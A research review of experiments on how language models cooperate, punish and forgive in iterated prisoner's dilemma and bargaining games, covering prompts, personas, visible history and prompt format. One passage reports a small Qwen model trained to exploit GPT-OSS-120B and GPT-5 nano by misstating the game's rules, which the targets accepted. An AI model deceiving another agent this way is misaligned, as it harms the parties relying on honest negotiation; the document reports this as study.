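Forgiving the partner after one round of punishment would have lowered GPT-4's score in this game from 90 points to 74 and raised the partner's by 64. The researchers do not report the same prompt with a partner who kept defecting, so we can't tell whether the prompt would also have made GPT-4 tolerate repeated exploitation. That question matters more for an agent in practical use, because a dishonest partner can claim that any defection was a mistake.

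The researchers' other technique, called social chain-of-thought, has the model predict the partner's next move before choosing its own. They developed it for a coordination game in which both players earn points only if they choose the same option, but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. When its partner alternated, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, even though it could predict the alternation correctly from round 5. When it had to predict the partner's move first, it began to take turns.

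In one experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of both games against GPT-4, either with or without social chain-of-thought. They knew only that their partner might be a person or a machine. Joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was slightly more common when GPT-4 predicted first, but participants' average scores did not differ. This increase may not reflect forgiveness, because joint cooperation also rises if either side defects less to begin with.

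Unlike people, GPT-4 played the last round like any other, and its behaviour did not change when the researchers varied the probability that the game would continue. Its strictness was therefore probably not a calculated response to a short game.

### People playing against GPT-5.2

Anwar and Georgalos had 180 people play against GPT-5.2 and 54 play against one another. Each person played seven games with a continuation probability of 0.8 and payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0. The people paired with GPT-5.2 could not chat, could chat before the first round of each game, or could chat before every round. The human pairs chatted before every round.

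Participants knew whether their partner was an AI system. GPT-5.2 ran as a reasoning model at medium effort and started afresh in each game, so defections in one game could not affect its play in the next. The game never altered a player's chosen move. All participants played games of the same lengths, with 30 rounds in total.

The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| Partner and chat | First round of a game | All rounds | Last three games |
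|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 57.7% | 48.9% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 91.5% | 84.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 88.9% | 84.7% | 82.9% |
| Another person, chat before every round | 82.8% | 76.3% | 80.0% |

One conversation at the start of a game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. People cooperated about 8 points more with GPT-5.2 than with another person, but this difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

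GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten in every condition. It almost never defected first in games without chat, and rarely did in games with chat. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

Without chat, GPT-5.2 punished defections for an average of 2.4 rounds, compared with averages of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds for people. Where the average was 0.5, people must have left at least half of the defections unpunished.

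### Estimating strategies when most people cooperate

Anwar and Georgalos used Dal Bó and Fréchette's method to estimate which strategies produced these moves. Their six candidates were constant defection, constant cooperation, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, win-stay lose-shift, and a strategy that punishes a defection for two rounds. If players make the move their strategy prescribes with probability γ, and m of a player's n moves match strategy k, the probability of those moves under that strategy is

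P(moves | k) = γ^m × (1 − γ)^(n − m)

The method averages this probability over the six strategies, weighting each by its share of the population, and finds the shares and γ that best fit everyone's moves.

A few moves can decide the result. Suppose γ is 0.94, and 29 of a person's 30 moves match tit-for-tat while 27 match constant cooperation. The moves are then about 245 times more likely under tit-for-tat than under constant cooperation, because of a difference of two matching moves. But if neither player ever defects, every candidate except constant defection fits equally well.

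Constant defection is much easier to identify because it differs from the other strategies in the first round. The estimate that 40% of people defected unconditionally when they could not chat is therefore fairly credible. It also fits the raw data, in which people defected in 42% of first rounds.

The estimates for cooperative players are much less certain. Among people who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round, the estimated share of unconditional cooperators was 40%, but it was only 12% when an earlier version of the paper used just the last three games. Tit-for-tat, which was absent over all seven games, had a 21% share in those three, although people's overall cooperation had hardly changed. Some people may have switched strategies, but the method may also have shifted the estimated shares because of a few defections.

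GPT-5.2's estimates, also from that version, are a useful check because the model started each game with no memory of the others. It had no information about how many games there were or which one it was playing, so there was no reason for its strategy to change over the session.

| Estimated strategy of GPT-5.2 | Chat before first round: all games | Last three | Chat before every round: all games | Last three |
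|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 47% | 75% | 66% | 47% |
| Grim trigger | 43% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant cooperation | 5% | 15% | 23% | 39% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% | 6% |
| Two-round punishment | 5% | 0% | 0% | 8% |

With chat before the first round, GPT-5.2's estimated share of grim trigger fell from 43% to 10%. This happened because the people it faced changed their play, or because three games had too few defections to tell the strategies apart, not because the model became more forgiving. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger differ only when a partner defects and then returns to cooperation, so games against a person who keeps defecting can't show which of the two the model is playing. Tit-for-tat still described the model best in every condition, including games without chat.

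### What unconditional defection earned

The people who always defected probably earned much less than they would have by cooperating. If GPT-5.2 played tit-for-tat, they earned 37 points in the first round of each game and 17 in every later round. Over seven games totalling 30 rounds, this adds up to 650 points, compared with 900 for steady cooperation. The researchers paid each person 8 pence a point for one randomly chosen game, so defectors could expect about £7.43 and cooperators £10.29, plus the fee for taking part. These sums are calculated, and defectors would have earned somewhat more if GPT-5.2 sometimes forgave them. Constant defection would have been the better choice only if forgiveness exceeded the 56% threshold for this game.

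People needed little trust in GPT-5.2 to prefer cooperation. Suppose the partner either plays grim trigger or always defects. Playing grim trigger earns an expected 150 points against grim trigger and 68 against a constant defector, while always defecting earns 105 and 85, respectively. Cooperation is the better opening if the chance of facing grim trigger is above 27%. GPT-5.2 opened by cooperating at least 90% of the time, so the people who defected were either far too pessimistic or had some other aim.

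Participants may have been trying to beat the machine. Against tit-for-tat, a constant defector finishes with 650 points and the model with 391, so the person outscores the model in every game but earns less than a cooperator would. This is conjecture, because Anwar and Georgalos did not ask participants what they expected or wanted. They do mention earlier work in which people readily exploited a cooperative machine.

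Cooperation rose only a little with experience. Without chat, it was 54.8% in the last three games, compared with 48.9% overall, although participants had by then seen GPT-5.2 open cooperatively and retaliate several times. Its punishments made defection unprofitable, but many people kept defecting.

### Was GPT-5.2 really harsher?

The two sets of punishments were responses to different events. Suppose a person defects in round 3 after mutual cooperation. In round 4 GPT-5.2 retaliates while the person goes back to cooperating, and both cooperate from round 5. GPT-5.2 has punished an unprovoked defection for one round. The person has not punished GPT-5.2's defection at all, but had provoked it and so had good reason to accept it.

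Because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, most of the defections its human partners faced were retaliation for their own defections. Their short punishments show that people often accepted retaliation they had provoked, but not how they would have treated a partner who betrayed them without cause. Fudenberg and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring leniency only after a partner's first defection from mutual cooperation.

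Persistent human defectors are another complication, because tit-for-tat defects for as long as its partner does. Against someone who always defected, it would have defected in 23 of the 30 rounds in this experiment, or 3.3 rounds per game. If such people triggered 60% of GPT-5.2's punishments, and everyone else returned to cooperation at once, plain tit-for-tat would average 2.4 rounds of punishment. The 60% is illustrative, but it is plausible when 40% of people defect in every game. An average of 2.4 could therefore come from a player that resumes cooperating once its partner does.

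Punishment that lasts to the end of a game is ambiguous for the same reason. Grim trigger punishes to the end whatever the partner does, but tit-for-tat also does so if the partner never stops defecting. Since games lasted only about four rounds on average, a punishment might also reach the end because the game stopped early. A better measure would count only the rounds in which GPT-5.2 kept defecting after the person started cooperating again. Tit-for-tat would score one, and a higher score would show that GPT-5.2 was harsher.

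The experiment also had no human pairs who played without chat. The figure of 2.4 rounds comes from the condition in which people were most hostile to GPT-5.2, and nobody measured how people treat one another in that condition under these exact rules. Dvorak and Fehrler, whose design Anwar and Georgalos adopted, ran human games without chat, but the signals that showed participants each other's moves were wrong a tenth of the time. Such errors tend to make people more lenient, so those games would not be a fair benchmark.

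Long punishments were unnecessary to deter defection in Anwar and Georgalos's game. Suppose GPT-5.2 had defected for one round after each exploitation and then cooperated again, even with a partner who was still defecting, as Claude Sonnet 4 did when Pal and colleagues showed it one round of history. A constant defector would alternate between 37 and 17 points and expect about 141 in total, less than the 150 from cooperation. With Axelrod's payoffs and the same continuation probability, constant defection against this strategy would score higher than cooperation.

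### How chat softened the punishment

GPT-5.2 used chat largely to announce how it would play. When chat was allowed only before the first round, 98% of its messages included a rule for playing the game. About half described tit-for-tat, and in 17% GPT-5.2 threatened to defect permanently after a defection. Only 21% of people's messages included a rule. With chat before every round, GPT-5.2 threatened permanent punishment in less than 2% of its messages, perhaps because it could respond to each defection as it happened.

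It also discussed forgiveness or repair in 19% of its messages, typically saying that it would defect in this round but return to cooperation if the other player cooperated. This is ordinary tit-for-tat, but announcing it spares the other player from guessing whether returning to cooperation will work. Without that information, a person facing retaliation has to risk a payoff of zero to find out. By calculation, the risk is worth taking if the chance that the model is playing tit-for-tat rather than grim trigger is above about one third.

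Anwar and Georgalos report that participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. The abstract seems to attribute this to people, but the counts in the appendix suggest that it mainly reflects GPT-5.2's behavior. The figure for threats comes from 108 cases in which a player wrote a threat after the partner had defected in the previous round. People wrote only about 14 threats in that condition, while GPT-5.2 wrote about 544, so at least 94 of the 108 must have come from the model.

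This gives a rough measure of how much chat softened GPT-5.2. Players defected after 54 of the 108 threats. A few of those players were people, so GPT-5.2's own rate was between 43% and 57%, depending on what those people did. A strict tit-for-tat player would have defected every time. Human pairs wrote no threats in their 932 recorded messages, so there is no matching figure for people.

A threat followed by cooperation was not necessarily empty. The threat may have applied only to the next defection, or the person may have promised in the conversation to cooperate. If GPT-5.2 forgave half of all defections, its forgiveness rate would be just below the level at which a player gains by always defecting in this game. But the 108 cases include only defections after which it wrote a threat, and it may have been stricter or more forgiving after the others.

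## What prompts, personas and visible history change

A single sentence about possible mistakes made GPT-4 resume cooperating with a partner that had defected once. Other text might stop a forgiving model from tolerating repeated defection. Researchers have tried four kinds: a persona (a character for the model to play), an explicit rule for choosing moves, a reminder about the horizon (the rounds still to come), and a longer or shorter record of past rounds. They often report only the change in overall cooperation, which doesn't show whether the model became more reciprocal.

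### A test for restored reciprocity

The two rates that matter here are how often the model cooperates with a partner who always cooperates (a) and with one who always defects (b). With Axelrod's payoffs, the first partner averages 3a points a round and the second 1 + 4b. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of rounds with each partner. The table uses invented rates to show how different prompts might change how often it cooperates.

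| Effect of the prompt | Cooperates with cooperator | Cooperates with defector | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 60% | 60% | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Raises a only | 100% | 60% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Lowers b only | 60% | 25% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Raises both | 100% | 100% | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Lowers both | 25% | 25% | 0.75 | 2.0 |
| Raises a and lowers b | 100% | 25% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

A partner earns more by cooperating only in the last row. With each change alone, defecting still earns slightly more. Defecting always earns more against a model that cooperates with cooperators and defectors at the same rate x, because 1 + 4x is larger than 3x. If a model already cooperates with nearly every cooperator, lowering b is enough to make cooperating the better choice.

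The models in the first and last rows give their partners opposite incentives, yet they can have nearly the same overall cooperation rate. If half of the partners cooperate and half defect, the first model cooperates in 60% of rounds and the last in 62.5%.

### Personas

Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, gave personas to three versions of GPT-3.5 from 2023, all now obsolete. They wrote three descriptions for each of four types of character: altruistic (such as a selfless philanthropist), cooperative (a diplomatic negotiator), competitive (a ruthless equities trader) and selfish (a cunning strategist). A neutral group had a bland description, such as a helpful assistant, or none at all. Phelps and Russell also randomly varied incidental features of the prompt, such as capital letters and the order of the two options, so that their effects would not be mistaken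 for those of the persona.

Each game lasted six rounds, with payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 0. The partner always cooperated, always defected, or played tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation in one version and defection in another. Phelps and Russell ran 32,400 games and left out about a tenth of them because the model refused to play or gave an invalid answer.

Overall cooperation broadly matched the descriptions, at 67% for altruists, 62% for cooperators, 56% for the neutral group, 41% for selfish characters and 34% for competitors. The next table separates the two rates for the June 2023 version of the model. The rates are calculated from the coefficients of Phelps and Russell's statistical model for a typical prompt, and the points are calculated from those rates. The table uses the same figure for cooperators and the neutral group against a constant defector because their behavior did not differ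 significantly.

| Persona | Cooperates with cooperator | Cooperates with defector | Cooperator earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 66% | 38% | 3.32 | 4.53 |
| Cooperative | 80% | 38% | 3.98 | 4.53 |
| Altruistic | 83% | 49% | 4.15 | 4.95 |
| Selfish | 35% | 23% | 1.76 | 3.93 |
| Competitive | 23% | 21% | 1.17 | 3.86 |
| Tit-for-tat (for comparison) | 100% | 17% | 5.00 | 3.67 |

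No persona restored reciprocity. The cooperative persona made the model cooperate more with cooperators but no less with defectors. The altruistic persona made it cooperate more with both, and the selfish and competitive personas made it cooperate less with both. With every persona, a partner would have earned more by defecting than by cooperating, although the cooperative persona cut this advantage from 1.21 points a round to 0.55.

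The altruistic persona had a more extreme effect on the November 2023 version. By the same calculation, this version cooperated in 82% of rounds with a constant defector and 89% with a constant cooperator. The defector would have averaged about 6.3 points and the cooperator 4.4. Phelps and Russell had predicted that altruists would cooperate whatever their partner did, so the model was arguably doing what the prompt asked.

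The cooperative persona failed to produce something like tit-for-tat, as the researchers had expected it to. In all three versions of the model, it cooperated about as often with a constant defector as with a tit-for-tat partner that opened with a defection. A tit-for-tat player would have cooperated in one round out of six with the first partner and three out of six with the second.

The level of cooperation suggests forgiveness. A cooperation rate of 38% over six rounds is about 1.3 rounds more than tit-for-tat would give a constant defector. The November version cooperated about 62% of the time, or 2.7 rounds more than tit-for-tat. Similar treatment of the two partners does not by itself show forgiveness, because a grim-trigger player would also treat them alike, cooperating with each in the first round and never again.

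The persona descriptions may explain this, since none of the cooperative ones covers what to do when a partner defects. One describes someone who always seeks the best outcome for everyone, which a model could easily take as a reason to keep cooperating. Phelps and Russell did not test a persona that was cooperative but intolerant of exploitation.

### An explicit rule

A prompt can include an explicit rule for responding to defection. Piche and colleagues used such a prompt as a baseline for the agents they trained. For the iterated prisoner's dilemma, they instructed an untrained model to open with A, the cooperative move, and then to "play exactly what the other agent played in the previous round", stressing twice that this was crucial. They did not name the game, and they labeled the moves A and B.

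They report that the prompted model played much like tit-for-tat. Over the game's ten rounds, a model that followed tit-for-tat perfectly would average 3 points per round with a constant cooperator and 0.9 with a constant defector, which could exploit it only in the first round. The defector would average 1.4, less than half of the 3 points it could average by cooperating.

This is the best evidence that a prompt can produce reciprocal play, though it is limited. The comparison did not include the same model without the rule, so it doesn't show how much the rule changed the model's play. Following the rule also required little judgement, since the model only had to copy a letter.

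The approach worked less well in two bargaining games, where the prompts had to define cooperation first. In one, two players divided hats, books and balls, each worth 1 or 10 points to a player. Cooperating meant leaving each item to whoever valued it more and splitting items they valued equally, while defecting meant claiming everything.

In the other game, two players divide ten coins. Each player is privately dealt rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages before making their claims, so cooperating also means being honest about one's hand. Piche and colleagues found that the prompted model did not achieve robust cooperation in either game.

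The model may have applied the rule badly, but the rule was also incomplete. It covered full cooperation and full defection, but not a partner who claims six coins after being dealt the losing hand. Agents in real negotiations would meet many such cases.

Training did better in the coin game. Agents trained to maximise the two players' combined score earned 17.5 points a round against greedy agents, which earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment, the method that accounts for how the opponent learns, earned 26.2 against the greedy agents' 30.0. Pairs of Advantage Alignment agents earned 41.6 each, compared with 27.5 for pairs of greedy agents. They therefore cooperated with each other and were hard to exploit, although two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

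Piche and colleagues also used the coin game to train a small Qwen model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B. The Qwen model began to succeed after about 50 training steps, sometimes by misstating the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. A single training run against GPT-5 nano, also at low reasoning effort, had a similar result after about 150 steps.

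These failures have more to do with credulity than with forgiveness. A tit-for-tat rule would help only if the model noticed that the other side had lied. The researchers did not train an opponent against the model with the tit-for-tat prompt, so nobody knows whether the rule would have worked against such an opponent.

### The horizon and the visible record

Reminding a model of future rounds does less than giving it a rule. Jung and colleagues' reminder made Qwen3 more cooperative with generous partners but barely affected Llama's tendency to reward betrayal. In the longer games of *The Memory Curse* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues told all their agents that another round was very likely and asked them to aim for long-term rewards. Cooperation still collapsed in many games when the agents could see more past rounds.

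Seven open models played the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game and the traveler's dilemma for up to 500 rounds. Each game had two or three players, all copies of the same model. The prompt showed each player between 0 and 80 past rounds. The table gives some of the cooperation rates.

| Game and model | No rounds shown | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
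| Prisoner's dilemma: GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 92% | 23% | 21% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: Mistral 7B | 82% | 97% | 96% | 85% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: the other five models | 3–54% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public goods: GPT-OSS-120B | 0% | 75% | 23% | 4% |
| Public goods: Llama 3.3 70B | 3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust game: Gemma 3 12B | 1% | 51% | 32% | 10% |

Agents that see no history cannot reciprocate, and most of them cooperated little. In the prisoner's dilemma, all seven models had cooperation rates of at least 99% when they could see one previous round. Liu and colleagues found that longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, an effect they call the memory curse. In the prisoner's dilemma, it affected only two of the seven models.

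Their explanation is that an occasional defection provokes retaliation, and both stay in the log. A defection drops out of a two-round log after two rounds but stays in an 80-round log for 80. To check that the log's content was the cause, not its length, they replaced 78 of the 80 visible rounds in the trust game with invented mutual cooperation. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way.

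None of this shows how the models would treat a persistent defector. Because each model played a copy of itself, a fall in cooperation could mean that the models had become stricter after defections, less willing to return cooperation, or both. The invented records would also hide a real defector's past, which would probably make an agent given them easier to exploit.

A more informative experiment paired an agent that saw 2 rounds with a copy that saw 80. In the trust game, the Llama 4 Scout agent with the longer history cooperated 28 percentage points less than its partner. In a three-player public goods game with GPT-OSS-20B, one agent with a short history cooperated 33 points more than its two partners with long ones. Liu and colleagues call the persistence of the short-history agents a strength, a form of "functional forgiveness". But these agents kept cooperating with partners who cooperated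 much less, so the result could also be a sign of excess forgiveness.

The effect of history also varied across experiments in which models saw a partner's defections. Seeing more history made Claude Sonnet 4 stricter but Llama 2 and Llama 3.3 more lenient, so changing the length of the log is not a reliable way to make a model reciprocate.

Liu and colleagues also had the models answer without first reasoning, which generally made cooperation less sensitive to the length of the history. The largest difference was for Llama 3.3 with 80 visible rounds, where it cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. This must have been in the trust game, since the model cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning in the other three games. The difference overstates the usual effect, because the researchers chose the game with the biggest difference for each model.

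Finally, they trained Mistral 7B on examples of reasoning that looked ahead to future rounds. The examples came only from the public goods game, but with 80 visible rounds the model's cooperation also rose from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and from 35% to 100% in the trust game. This supports their view that forward-looking reasoning sustains cooperation, but 98% of the training examples ended in a cooperative move, and a model that had learned to cooperate with everyone would produce the same scores. A few games against a constant defector would distinguish forward-looking reasoning from unconditional cooperation.

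### The same prompt in a different format

A prompt's format can have a large effect even when its content stays the same. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote the same persona in three versions, as a paragraph, a bullet list and a small table. The persona was a strategic player who wants the highest long-term payoff and studies the opponent for patterns to exploit. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* is a longer study by the same team with the same set-up, so the two are not independent evidence.

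When two copies of GPT-5.2 played ten rounds against each other, they cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph format and 23.0% with the bullet-list format. The largest gap in cooperation between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

We can learn more about reciprocity from the results against fixed partners. Against a constant cooperator, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, and 1.46 more than with the bullet list. Cooperating with this partner earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so GPT-5.2 must have always cooperated when given the paragraph and always defected when given the table. The same calculation implies that it cooperated in 73% of rounds when given the bullet list.

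Ye and colleagues also found that the table produced GPT-5.2's lowest cooperation rate against every other fixed partner, including the constant defector. An experiment with only constant defectors would have made the table look like an improvement, even though the model had also stopped cooperating with a partner who never defected.

The bullet list changed GPT-5.2's cooperation much more between copies than against fixed partners, where the average change was 27 points. Simple retaliation could explain most of the difference. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.73 in the first round and after its partner cooperates, but never after its partner defects. With a constant cooperator, it cooperates in 73% of rounds. With a copy of itself, its chance of cooperating in round t is 0.73^t, because each copy answers a defection with a defection. Over ten rounds this averages 26%, close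 to the measured 23%. If GPT-5.2 played roughly this way, the bullet list made it less willing to return cooperation, and it forgave almost no defections.

It is less clear why the format mattered so much. The bullet list gives being strategic and competitive its own line, while the paragraph mentions competitiveness only at the end of a sentence, so the emphasis differs slightly. The program also recorded a defection whenever it could not read an answer after one retry, so a format that led to more unreadable answers would have made the model look less cooperative.

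The 27-point average is hard to interpret because it ignores the direction of each change. A prompt that raised cooperation with cooperators by 27 points and lowered it with defectors by 27 would move the agent much closer to reciprocity, but it would get the same score as a prompt that lowered both by 27.

The team also described the same payoffs in different words. One version presented the choice as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person for personal gain, which increased cooperation fairly consistently. The largest gap between descriptions was 19.3 points when copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, and at most 9 points for the other models. Describing defection as exploitation may also make retaliation seem wrong, which would make the model more cooperative with defectors too. This is conjecture, but it is a reason to be careful with moral language in an agent's instructions.

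The format of the history had the least consistent effect. Past rounds appeared as a table or as sentences, with or without totals such as each player's cooperation rate. When copies of the same model played each other, the format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points, and the differences for the other three models were not statistically significant. Llama 2 may have used such totals to decide how much defection to tolerate. But these games are a poor test of whether totals make a newer model more or less forgiving, because copies that cooperate most of the time have few defections to forgive.
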